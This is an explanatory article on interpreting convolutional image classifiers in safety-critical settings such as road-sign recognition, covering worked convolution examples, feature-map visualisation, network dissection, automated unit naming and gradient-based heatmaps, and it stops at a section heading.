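# Explaining convolutional image classifiers from the inside: layer-wise visualisation and neuron ablation in safety-critical perception

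## What happens inside a convolutional classifier, and what there is to explain

A convolutional neural network computes a score for each category it can report by passing an image's pixels through many layers. Each layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, over the output of the previous layer. A training algorithm, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers by adjusting them in small steps over many labelled images until the scores mostly match the labels. ResNet-50, a widely used network of this kind, has 25.6 million trained numbers, and reading them would not explain why a photograph was classified as a speed limit of 50 rather than 80. Researchers therefore display what each layer computes, make pictures of what single filters respond to, and switch filters off to see what changes.

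The demand for explanations is strongest where a wrong output can hurt someone. *Edge Physical AI Deployment of Vision Transformers on Heterogeneous Edge GPU* (Abdul Majeed, Meribout and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perception error in a car can carry over into prediction, planning and control. In *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, Zhang and Li (2019) reviewed 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 and concluded that industry had a crucial need for more interpretable networks. They described the decision-making part of a self-driving car as almost a black box, which people have to trust without knowing how it works. Their aviation example, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, kept learning during operation, so checks before use could not be enough. In medicine, *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*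 counts 1,357 AI-enabled devices on the US Food and Drug Administration's list, 780 of them for interpreting images and signals. A maker in any of these fields also has to persuade an assessor that the product is safe, and a good test score does not show what the score depends on.

### Where convolutional networks remain in use

Convolutional networks now share this work with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute how much each patch should draw on the others. Abdul Majeed and colleagues call one of these, the Swin Transformer, the de facto standard for multi-scale perception in autonomous driving. Their experiment also shows why convolutional networks remain in use. They used an embedded computer, NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, with two accelerators that are designed for convolutional networks and cannot run several standard transformer operations. The team had to substitute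 approximations, which lowered the F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false detections) by about 2%.

*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) directly compares 19 models trained to sort cropped photographs of road signs into 454 classes. The table shows five that illustrate the overall results. The last, CLIP, is a transformer previously trained to match images with captions.

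| Model | Type | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy, all crops | Accuracy, crops under 30×30 pixels | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | small convolutional | 2.54 | 92.65% | 87.89% | 446 |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 25.6 | 92.60% | 87.68% | 434 |
| ConvNeXt | modernised convolutional | 50.22 | 94.28% | 90.88% | 254 |
| Vision Transformer | transformer | 86.56 | 92.44% | 86.22% | 266 |
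| CLIP | image-text transformer | 149.6 | 95.33% | 93.13% | 294 |

The best convolutional network beats the plain transformer, and CLIP beats both. Zhao and colleagues caution that CLIP also differs in its pretraining data and in how they adapted it, so its lead cannot be attributed to architecture alone. The speeds come from a desktop graphics card and are a poor guide to speeds on a chip in a car.

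Convolutional networks are still common elsewhere. Ultralytics, a vendor of the largely convolutional YOLO detectors, claims in *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) that the family remains the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. In medical research, *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* found convolutional architectures in 115 of 127 studies and transformers in 25, mainly studies from 2024 onwards.

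### One filter, worked by hand

Take a patch of five by five pixels, in grey for simplicity. A bright vertical stroke (value 5) stands on a dark ground (value 1) and stops one row above the bottom. The filter is a grid of nine weights:

$$
\text{patch}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&5&5&1\\1&1&5&5&1\\1&1&5&5&1\\1&1&5&5&1\\1&1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}
\qquad
\text{filter}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}
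$$

Lay the filter over the top left corner, multiply each weight by the pixel beneath it, and add the nine products. Every row gives (−1)(1) + (0)(1) + (1)(5) = 4, so the sum is 12. Now add the bias, one more trained number that belongs to the filter, here −2. The result is 10. Then move the filter one pixel to the right and repeat. It fits in three positions across and three down, which makes nine results:

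$$
\begin{pmatrix}10&10&-14\\10&10&-14\\6&6&-10\end{pmatrix}
\;\xrightarrow{\;\text{ReLU}\;}\;
\begin{pmatrix}10&10&0\\10&10&0\\6&6&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

The arrow stands for the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(*x*, 0), which turns every negative number into zero. The right-hand column was negative because brightness falls from left to right there. After the ReLU, this filter responds only to edges that go from dark to bright.

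The grid on the right is a feature map. A filter and its feature map make up a *unit*, which many papers call a neuron or a channel. A unit's activation can mean its value at one position or a summary of the whole map, and the choice changes the value reported. In this map, the maximum is 10 and the mean is about 5.8.

A colour image consists of three grids, for red, green and blue. The filter then has nine weights for each grid, 27 in all, and the products all go into one sum, as Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, set out. In deeper layers the input grids are the feature maps of the layer before. With 64 of those, a 3×3 filter has 576 weights. In general, unit *k* has at position (*i*, *j*) the activation

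$$
a_k(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\;b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{m,n}w_{k,c}(m,n)\,x_c(i+m,\,j+n)\Big),
$$

where *x*<sub>c</sub> is input grid number *c*, *w* holds the weights and *b* is the bias. The same weights serve at every position, so a stroke in another corner of the image gives the same numbers in another corner of the map.

The width of the map is the number of positions the filter can take across the input. For an input *i* pixels wide, a filter *k* pixels wide, a border of *p* zeros on each side and a stride of *s* pixels per move, Dumoulin and Visin give this width as ⌊(*i* + 2*p* − *k*)/*s*⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. For the patch above, the width is (5 − 3)/1 + 1 = 3.

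### What lies between the filters

Pooling shrinks a map by replacing each small block with one number. The 2×2 block at the bottom right of the map above holds 10, 0, 6 and 0, which max-pooling replaces with 10 and average pooling with 4. Pooling makes the output less sensitive to small shifts of the image, but it discards the exact position of the response within the block.

Pooling also widens the *receptive field*, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines as all the elements in earlier layers that may affect a given value. *Automatic Building Extraction in Aerial Scenes Using Convolutional Networks* (2016) shows how to find its width in pixels by counting backwards through a filter of width 3, a pooling step of width 2 and another filter of width 3. One value in the last map depends on 3 neighbouring values in the pooled map, which depend on 6 in the map before pooling,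 which depend on 8 pixels of the image. After fifty layers, the receptive field can be larger than the whole image. A strong value in one corner of a deep map may therefore be caused by something elsewhere in the image.

Many networks insert a further step between the sum and the ReLU. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed it to speed up training, and with a retuned training recipe they matched the accuracy of an existing network in 14 times fewer steps. Batch normalisation rescales the filter's sum *x* as

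$$
y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta .
$$

During training, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the unit's values over all positions and all images in the current batch. Afterwards they stay fixed at averages from the training data. Training also sets γ and β, one pair per feature map, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The filter's bias is dropped because subtracting the mean would cancel it, and β serves as the bias instead. Suppose μ = 4, σ² = 25, γ = 2 and β = 3. A sum of 12 becomes 2 × (12 − 4)/5 + 3 = 6.2. If all the filter's weights are then set to zero, the sum is 0 everywhere but the output is 2 × (0 − 4)/5 + 3 = 1.4 everywhere, so zeroing the weights does not switch the unit off.

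The remaining part is the *residual connection*, from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), the paper behind ResNet-50. A block of a few layers computes some function F of its input **x**, and the network then adds the input back on:

$$
\mathbf{y}=F(\mathbf{x})+\mathbf{x}.
$$

If an incoming map has the value 5 at some position and the block computes 0.7 for that position, the next block receives 5.7. Without the block's contribution, it would still receive 5. The addition only works if both sides have the same shape, so where a block changes the size or number of the maps, a *projection layer* on the shortcut converts the input first, giving **y** = F(**x**) + W<sub>s</sub>**x**. In ResNet-50 the projection is a convolution with 1×1 filters. Each filter mixes the incoming maps at a single position and cannot respond to a shape by itself, but everything that travels along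 the shortcut at that point has to pass through the projection.

### A road sign from pixels to confidence

Suppose a detector has cut a 50 km/h sign out of a camera image. Zhao and colleagues resize every such crop to 224×224 pixels, which, with three colour values per pixel, gives 150,528 numbers. ResNet-50 first applies 64 filters of 7×7 with stride 2, producing 64 maps of 112×112, and pools these to 56×56. Sixteen residual blocks then reduce the maps to 28×28, 14×14 and finally 7×7, while increasing their number to 2,048.

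Units in different layers respond to different features. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes a first layer that picks up edges and coloured blobs, and deeper layers that respond to general shapes and parts of objects. For the sign, one might expect units to respond to pieces of the red rim in early layers and something like a digit in later ones, but this is a guess until someone examines them.

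At the end the network averages each 7×7 map into one number. A fully connected layer, in which every input has a weight for every output, turns the 2,048 averages into 454 class scores. The softmax function converts the scores *z* into shares that add up to one:

$$
p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{n}e^{z_n}} .
$$

Suppose the class "limit 50" scores 9, "limit 60" scores 7, "limit 80" scores 6 and the other 451 classes score 0. Then *e*⁹ is about 8,103 and the sum over all classes is about 10,054, so the network reports "limit 50" with a softmax confidence of 81%. "Limit 60" gets 11%. The confidence is a share of a fixed total, not a measured rate of being right. Given a crop that shows a lamp post and no sign, the network would still divide 100% among the 454 classes.

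### Three questions about a unit

An engineer may want to know **what one of the 2,048 final units responds to**, that is, which possible images raise its activation. Qin and colleagues describe two ways of finding out. One compares the unit's maps with labelled objects, parts, materials and colours, and the other synthesises an image that maximises the unit's activation.

She may instead take a single photograph and ask **where in this image it responds**. The feature map is a first answer, and heatmaps are a related one for the whole network. Zhao and colleagues print heatmaps beside their accuracy figures. In their examples, the heatmaps for ResNet-101 highlight the digits and contours of a sign, while those for the small network ShuffleNetV2 often mark incomplete or peripheral regions.

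Or she may ask **what would change without it**, that is, which class and confidence the network would output for this photograph if the unit were switched off.

Observation can show what a unit responds to and where in the image it responds. The images may be chosen or even synthesised, but the trained network is left unchanged. Asking what would change if a unit were set to zero is a different kind of question, as a small example shows. Suppose units A and B have identical activations on every image, both strong wherever a digit 5 appears, with an average of 0.5 on the sign above. Any picture of what A responds to, or map of where it responds, then applies equally to B. But the last layer gives A a weight of 2 towards "limit 50" and B a weight of 0, and neither has any weight towards another class. Setting A to zero lowers the score for "limit 50" from 9 to 8 and the confidence from 81%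 to 60%, while setting B to zero changes nothing. If A's weight were 5, setting A to zero would lower the score to 6.5, and the network would report "limit 60".

Researchers can read a unit's effect on the score directly from the weights only in the last layer. Signals from earlier units pass through many ReLUs before reaching the score, and which ReLUs pass a signal on depends on the image. To measure an earlier unit's effect, researchers have to intervene by running the network again with the unit changed. They call this intervention ablation when the change removes the unit's influence.

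Intervention also takes much more computing time than recording responses. ResNet-50 has 26,560 filters, and the road-sign test set has 233,611 images. One run per image yields all the maps at once, so at the 434 images per second that Zhao and colleagues measured, recording every unit's response to every test image takes about nine minutes. Removing each unit in turn and repeating the whole test would take about 165 days.

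## Reading feature maps layer by layer

Engineers usually start by recording a network's responses, because this takes much less work than removing units. *Feature-map inspection* is the study of these recordings in an unaltered network. The simplest method is to put one photograph through the network and display the maps as pictures. An engineer can also rank a large collection of photographs by how strongly each activates a chosen unit and look at the top few, or trace one activation deep in the network back through the layers to the pixels that produced it.

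*Decoding CNN based Object Classifier Using Visualization* (Mukhopadhyay, Mukherjee and Biswas, 2020) shows raw feature maps from a VGG-16 classifier for cars, motorbikes, bicycles and airplanes. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers, and the maps come from convolutional layers 3, 7, 10 and 13. The early maps still resemble the photograph and keep its edges and contours. Deeper maps are coarser and harder to read, and more of them are blank. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest that the photographs may have lacked the features these units respond to. This is plausible, because a unit that detects wings should produce a blank map for a photograph of a motorbike. A blank map is therefore not a sign of a fault. Bright maps can also mislead. If the software scales each map separately to run from black to white, a map that peaks at 0.1 looks as bright as one that peaks at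 10.

Researchers cannot tell what a unit responds to from a single photograph, so they collect its *top-activating images*. They run thousands of photographs through the network, record the unit's highest activation on each, and keep the top nine, fifteen or sixty. They often crop each photograph to the receptive field of the position where the unit peaked. The method works on any network and needs no mathematics beyond sorting, but a person still has to decide what the photographs have in common.

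### From an activation back to pixels

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses a *deconvolutional network*, or deconvnet, which runs a network's layers in reverse, to find what individual units in a modified AlexNet respond to. The original AlexNet has five convolutional layers and became known in 2012 for its results on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The nine photographs that most strongly activated one unit had different objects in the foreground, and the deconvnet showed that the unit was responding to the grass behind them.

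The procedure begins with an ordinary forward run. At every max-pooling step, the program stores the position of the largest value in each block, which Zeiler and Fergus call a switch. The researcher then picks one activation, sets all others in that layer to zero, and repeats three operations until she reaches the pixels:

1. **Unpool.** Write each value back to the position that its switch recorded, and fill the rest of the block with zeros.
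2. **Rectify.** Set negative values to zero, since the maps of the forward run contained none.
3. **Filter.** Apply the same filters as in the forward run, flipped vertically and horizontally. Each value then spreads over the area below it as a scaled copy of the filter's weights.

For example, with the edge filter whose rows are (−1, 0, 1), max-pooling reduced the bottom right block of the feature map from 10, 0, 6 and 0 to 10, and the switch records the 10's position as "top left". Unpooling puts the 10 back in that corner of the block, and rectifying leaves it unchanged. Filtering then turns it into three rows of (−10, 0, 10), dark on the left and bright on the right, over the left edge of the stroke.

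The result contains the filter's weights, scaled by the activation and put in the right place, but not the stroke's own brightness values, 1 and 5. A reconstruction from a deep layer uses many switches, which is why, according to Zeiler and Fergus, it resembles a piece of the original photograph. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) tested this dependence on switches with a network that had no max-pooling and therefore no switches. The deconvnet failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure for that network's higher layers. ResNet-50 max-pools only once, near the input, so we should expect the same problem with its higher layers.

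Zeiler and Fergus projected the nine strongest activations per unit for randomly selected units in each layer. In layer 2 they saw corners and combinations of edge and colour, and in layer 3 they saw text and textures such as mesh. The features in layer 4 were more class-specific, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs. In layer 5 they saw whole objects in varied poses, including keyboards and dogs.

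To check the projections, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the total activation of its strongest layer-5 map. The activation dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the projection, which is good evidence that the projection had found the right part of the image. The check also showed that the strongest map does not always respond to the part of the image that most affects the classification. In a photograph of a car, the strongest layer-5 map responded to lettering on the car, but the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to the wheel. They print three examples of this check, too few to tell how often such a mismatch happens.

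The pictures also led Zeiler and Fergus to change AlexNet's design. AlexNet's first-layer filters are 11×11 pixels and move four pixels at a time (a stride of 4). Zeiler and Fergus found that these filters picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and that the second layer showed aliasing, which is false patterns caused by sampling too sparsely. They reduced the filters to 7×7 and the stride to 2. On ImageNet's validation images, the top-5 error (the share of images whose correct class is not among the five highest scores) was 18.1% for their copy of AlexNet and 16.5% for the new network. The new network also had denser connections in layers 3 to 5, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter and stride changes, but it did test whether the redesign as a whole reduced error.

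### Naming units by overlap

A ResNet-50 has too many filters for anyone to look through pictures for each one, and two people may describe the same pictures differently. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced network dissection, which names each unit by calculation. It uses photographs in which people outlined 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. A later version, in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), replaces the human outlines with those of a segmentation network, which labels every pixel. This version covers 1,825 concepts, most of them object parts, largely because the top, bottom, left and right half of every object each count as a part.

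The 2020 procedure first stretches the unit's maps to the size of the images. It then finds the activation that the unit exceeds at only 1% of all positions in all images. (The 2017 version used 0.5%.) Positions above this threshold are the unit's active region. For each concept, the program computes the *intersection over union*, or IoU:

$$
\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{number of positions both active and marked with the concept}}{\text{number of positions active, marked with the concept, or both}}
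$$

The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest IoU, provided that this reaches 4%.

Suppose there are 100 images with 100 positions each, or 10,000 positions in total. The unit's active region is then the 100 positions with the highest activations. Airplanes cover 30 positions, and 11 of these are active. The intersection is 11 and the union is 100 + 30 − 11 = 119, so the IoU is 9.2%. If no other concept has a higher IoU, the unit is an "airplane" unit, although 89 of its 100 active positions lie outside airplanes.

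Five hits would have been enough, since 5/125 is exactly 4%. Even five hits are far beyond chance, because 100 positions scattered at random would hit an airplane only 0.3 times on average. The fixed 1% also limits the IoU to 30%, since a unit active on all 30 airplane positions would still have 70 active positions elsewhere.

Bau and colleagues applied the 2020 version to a VGG-16 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The last convolutional layer has 512 units, which together match 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. These 93 concepts are fewer than the units partly because several units can match the same concept, as with "airplane" and "head". Two layers earlier, the units match only 28 object classes but 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours. The shift from parts towards whole objects agrees with what Zeiler and Fergus saw in a different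 network using a different method.

The 2017 study also tested whether the names were accurate. Raters looked at 15 image patches for each unit of an AlexNet trained on scenes and judged whether a phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from people and others from network dissection. The percentages cover only units that people had been able to describe.

| Layer | Units people could describe | Human phrase accepted | Network dissection's label accepted |
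|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Bau and colleagues attributed the poor result in the first layer to their vocabulary, which had too few words for simple patterns. A unit that responds to something outside the vocabulary scores badly, however consistent it is. For one unit in layer 4, the label from network dissection was "crosswalk", while a person chose "horizontal lines". That disagreement would matter in a car, because fences and shadows also have horizontal lines.

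When we name single units, we also assume that they are more meaningful than mixtures of units. At each position, a layer of 256 units outputs 256 numbers, and we could replace them with 256 random mixtures of the same numbers without losing information. When Bau and colleagues did this to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. The original units therefore match nameable concepts much better than random mixtures do.

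The network's accuracy does not depend on this fit. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained the layers above and reached 51.7% accuracy with the mixtures, against 51.9% with the original units. They also found fewer nameable units in an AlexNet with batch normalisation, and suspect that the normalisation makes it easier for training to settle on mixtures.

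### Is unit 150 an airplane detector?

Bau and colleagues call many of the units they name "detectors", and their main example is unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16. The network was trained without airplane labels. Its labels included scenes such as "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", which may or may not contain an airplane. Yet "airplane" fits unit 150 better than any other concept, with an IoU of 9.0%.

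That is close to the example worked by hand, and the same arithmetic applies. If airplanes cover less than 1% of all positions, which seems a safe assumption for a collection full of kitchens and streets, an IoU of 9.0% means that at most about a sixth of the unit's active region lies on airplanes. The IoU is low partly because the method makes every unit active at 1% of positions, however rare its object is. The segmentation network may also lower it, since the network's own outlines of objects reach a mean IoU of only 23.4% against human ones. Zhou and colleagues report higher values in other networks, with bus and airplane units above 25% on the 2017 version of the measure.

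Unit 150 looks much better in a second test. Bau and colleagues used images from ImageNet, which the network had never been trained on, and classified an image as an airplane whenever the unit's peak activation exceeded 23.4. This separated ImageNet's two airplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane", from the other 998 with a *balanced accuracy* of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplane images above the threshold and the share of other images below it, and random guessing would score 50%.

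The two results are compatible because the IoU depends on where in the image the unit is active, while the accuracy depends only on its highest activation anywhere in the image. A unit that peaked on the runway beside each airplane would have a low IoU but could still have a high accuracy.

Balanced accuracy also gives airplanes the same weight as all other classes combined, although airplanes are rare. If we assume for simplicity that both rates are 85.6%, and take one image from each of the 1,000 classes, about 1.7 of the 2 airplane images would be above the threshold, along with about 144 of the 998 other images. Only around 1 in 85 images above the threshold would show an airplane.

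So the name "airplane" is a fair summary of what tends to activate unit 150. Calling it an airplane "detector" would imply that a strong response means an airplane is present, which would usually be false at this threshold. Bau and colleagues also gathered a different kind of evidence by switching units off to see which scenes the network then got wrong.

### What the strongest images leave out

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, object to calling units "detectors" at all. Their best-documented case is a unit in AlexNet's first fully connected layer, where each unit gives one value per image instead of a map. They recorded its response to all 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. Of the 60 photographs that produced the strongest responses, 59 showed Monarch butterflies. An earlier rule required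 three quarters of a unit's top 60 images to show the same object, and by that rule this unit is a Monarch detector.

The top 60 images show neither the Monarchs that fail to activate the unit nor the many other images in the middle of its activation range. AlexNet correctly classified 1,241 Monarchs, and 1,182 of them fall below the top 60. Their activations are spread across the whole range from 0 to 95, with a mean of 39, and 72 Monarchs do not activate the unit at all. More than 120,000 photographs do activate it, but fewer than 1,200 of these are Monarchs.

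Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold that best separates Monarchs from everything else. The unit scores 0.82 on their measure, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 91% and is better than unit 150, but more than 99% of the images above that threshold were not Monarchs. Raising the threshold to the level of the top 60 images removes nearly all the false alarms but keeps only 5% of the Monarchs. Units that network dissection had ranked highest for "bus" in three other networks did no better, and none had buses in as many as three quarters of its top 60 images.

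Gale and colleagues concede that the selectivity required of a detector is partly a question of terminology. They suggest a modest standard, which is that at some threshold a detector should produce more hits than either misses or false alarms. They found no hidden unit they would call an object detector. Their sample covers most of AlexNet's later layers but only a few units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, so the finding is firm for AlexNet and weaker for other networks. They do accept that the Monarch unit responds to some still unidentified feature that is more common in Monarchs than elsewhere.

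Random mixtures of units can be just as misleading. Zhou and colleagues show one whose strongest images all seem to be about heads, although its IoU over the whole collection is lower than that of a real head unit. The few highest-ranked images in a large collection will often look alike, whatever produced the ranking. An easy remedy is to also sample images at random from the middle and bottom of the ranking, where most frames from a moving car will fall.

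### Naming units automatically

Outlining concepts in photographs is slow, and newer methods avoid it. CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses the image-text model CLIP. According to *From Colors to Classes* (2025), it takes the images that activate a unit most and picks, from a long list, the word that CLIP matches to them best. Every unit gets a word this way, even those with no clear theme, so *From Colors to Classes* sets a minimum similarity and ignores words that fall below it.

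Labels produced in bulk can also be too broad to tell units apart. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) labelled all layers of a ResNet-50 variant and found the familiar progression from textures to higher-level concepts. The most frequent label, "dog", was applied to more than 146 of 2,048 units.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) names units without a fixed list of candidates. A language model proposes a name, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's mean activation on these pictures becomes the name's score. The language model then uses the scores so far to try to propose a better name, and the process runs for ten rounds. For one unit, the early candidates included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the final name was "weightlifting". On average, the language model came up with the winning name for a quarter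 of the units, and the rest of the winning names came from the ImageNet class names that seed the search.

Zaigrajew and colleagues used the benchmark from *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), which generates pictures of the named concept and compares the unit's response to them with its response to control images. For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a picture of LINE's concept activated the unit more than a control image 97% of the time, against 87% for CLIP-Dissect. This measure, called AUC, shares a weakness with top-activating images. The Monarch unit would score very well on it, because a typical Monarch activates the unit more than a typical other image.

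*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applies two sanity checks to 18 measures of how well a concept describes a neuron. The checks essentially test whether a score gets worse when the concept's labels miss some images and when they include extra ones. AUC failed, and so did scoring only on strongly activating images. The paper concludes that nobody should rely on these measures alone.

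Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge this and add a test on the full range of responses. A separate image-text model rates how well a unit's name fits each image in a collection, and the researchers correlate these ratings with the unit's activations. LINE comes first or second for every network, which they take as a sign that its names describe more than the extreme responses. The test is a fair way to rank methods, but the correlation for ResNet-50 on ImageNet is 0.08, where 1 is perfect, so the name accounts for less than 1% of the variation in a typical unit's responses. Rare concepts and an imperfect rating model lower the correlation, but correcting for them would hardly make the names good predictors of ordinary behaviour.

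LINE also edited photographs to remove the named object. Removing the volcano or the steam train reduced the corresponding unit's activation almost to zero. In other cases the editing program left the object in place or introduced flaws, which makes it hard to tell a wrong name from a bad edit. The paper also notes that the method may follow only one theme of a unit that responds to several, and that it needs an image generator that can draw the subject, which may not exist for medical or satellite images.

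Other methods bring in images that leave the unit quiet. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) asks whether vision-language models name the units of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 better when they receive contrasting examples. *Concept induction* builds the contrast into a logical search. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, applied it to the 64 neurons of a fully connected layer in a scene classifier. For each neuron, the positive set *P* contains the images that reach at least 80% of its maximum activation, and the negative set *N* those at 20% or less. People had already listed the objects in every image. A program combines these lists with a hierarchy of concepts drawn from Wikipedia and searches for an expression *E*, such as "snowy mountain", with a high coverage:

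$$
\text{coverage}(E)=\frac{\text{images in }P\text{ that fit }E\;+\;\text{images in }N\text{ that do not}}{\text{all images in }P\text{ and }N}
$$

With 20 positive and 380 negative images, an expression that fits 19 of the positives and 5 of the negatives has a coverage of (19 + 375)/400 = 98.5%. But "giraffe", which presumably fits no image of a kitchen or a highway, would reach 380/400 = 95%, so high coverage by itself proves little when the negative set is large. Images between 20% and 80% of the maximum are not used to choose the name.

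Sen Sarma and colleagues therefore tested each neuron's name on new photographs from Google Images. They accepted a name if at least 80% of the photographs found under it activated the neuron, and 32 of the 64 neurons passed. Six of the 32 had the same name, "snowy mountain". They used the remaining photographs to check whether each neuron responded more to its own concept than to the other neurons' concepts. The difference was statistically significant for 29 of the 32.

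The size of the difference varied widely. The "crosswalk" neuron had a median activation of 3.20 on crosswalks and 0 on everything else, while the "fence" neuron had medians of 3.07 on fences and 1.61 on everything else. One of the two neurons named "cars" had medians of 1.58 on cars and 1.03 on everything else, and the test showed no significant difference between the two sets of responses.

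## Heatmaps that trace an output back through the layers

A name such as "crosswalk" summarises a unit's responses to many photographs. An engineer investigating one wrong output usually wants to know which part of a single photograph that output depended on. A *heatmap* shows this by scoring each region of the input for its contribution to the output. The software typically overlays the scores on the photograph, with high scores in red.

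A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the output, but not which feature the network detected there. If the heatmap for "limit 50" marks the first digit of the sign, the network may have responded to the shape of the 5 or merely to dark strokes on a white background. The heatmap would look the same in either case, even though a network that responds only to dark strokes could not tell this sign from a limit of 80.

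The phrase "share in the output" also has several definitions, and they can disagree about the same pixel.

### Input gradients

The simplest heatmap uses the *input gradient*, the rate at which a class score *S* changes when one pixel *x* changes slightly:

$$
E_{\text{grad}}=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}.
$$

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) defines *S* as the score before the softmax. Backpropagation works backwards from *S*, multiplying by each layer's weights and passing nothing through a ReLU whose output was zero. One backward pass gives the gradient of *S* with respect to every pixel.

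Take the edge filter and the 5×5 patch from the worked example, and let the score be the sum of the feature map, which is 52. Six positions of the map are active. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the weights that those six positions place on it:

$$
\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1&1&1&0\\-2&-2&2&2&0\\-3&-3&3&3&0\\-2&-2&2&2&0\\-1&-1&1&1&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

Brightening the central pixel by 0.1 would therefore raise the score by 0.3. The bottom row is uniformly dark but also has gradients, because a gradient measures how changing a pixel would affect the score rather than how much the pixel contributed to it.

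A common variant, *gradient × input*, multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, so the central pixel gets 3 × 5 = 15. The products add up to 64, and adding the bias of −2 at each of six active positions brings the total to 52. A pixel with the value 0 always gets 0, whatever the network computes. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient over a series of images that runs from a blank baseline to the photograph, then multiplies that average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline.

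Gradients through different hidden units can also cancel. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small network in which raising the second input increases the score through one hidden unit and decreases it by the same amount through another. The gradient for that input is zero, although both hidden units depend on it. The paper's method computes a separate heatmap for each chosen group of connected units, which can, for example, split the map for a fox into one for its eyes and one for its ears. The groups narrow down which units were involved, but an analyst still has to find out what those units respond to.

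*Guided backpropagation* changes the gradient calculation at each ReLU, where it also sets negative values in the backward signal to zero, as the deconvolutional network does. The resulting pictures are much cleaner than plain gradients, which made the method popular.

### Grad-CAM and the choice of layer

Gradients for single pixels tend to look like noise. *Grad-CAM* (2016) stops the backward run at a convolutional layer, normally the last one, and combines that layer's feature maps into a coarse heatmap. If *A*<sup>k</sup> is the map of unit *k* and *Z* the number of positions in it, then

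$$
\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad
\text{heatmap}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).
$$

The first formula gives each unit one weight, its average gradient. The second adds up the weighted maps and discards negative totals, which leaves the regions that support the class.

ResNet-50 averages each 7×7 map from its last convolutional layer and multiplies the average by a class weight, so α<sub>k</sub> at that layer is the class weight divided by 49. The earlier units A and B have identical maps but weights of 2 and 0 towards "limit 50", so Grad-CAM correctly includes A's map and leaves out B's. If a third unit responded to dark strokes in the same places as A, with the same weight, replacing A with it would not change the heatmap.

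The choice of layer affects the heatmap's resolution. For a photograph of 224×224 pixels, each cell of a 7×7 heatmap covers 32×32 pixels. One stage earlier, the maps are 14×14 and each cell covers 16×16 pixels. Heatmaps from even earlier layers are sharper, but they can be wrong.

Suppose a strip of road scene has four positions, with a sign at the left end and a fence at the right. An early edge unit outputs (4, 0, 0, 4), and an early unit for red outputs (2, 0, 0, 0). A deeper unit covers two positions at a time and computes max(0, edges + 2 × red − 5). It outputs 3 for the left half and 0 for the right half, and the score is their sum, 3.

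Grad-CAM at the deeper layer gives (3, 0), which marks only the half with the sign. At the early layer, the edge unit's gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0, averaging 0.5, and the red unit's gradients are 2, 2, 0 and 0, averaging 1. The heatmap is 0.5 × (4, 0, 0, 4) + 1 × (2, 0, 0, 0) = (4, 0, 0, 2). It marks the fence half as strongly as the sign, although erasing the fence would leave the score at 3. The error comes from averaging the gradient over positions, which gives the fence some of the influence that edges have at the sign.

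Anyone who publishes a Grad-CAM heatmap should name the layer and say how they chose it, because trying several layers and printing the best-looking result favours heatmaps that are plausible but may not be accurate.

### Relevance that adds up

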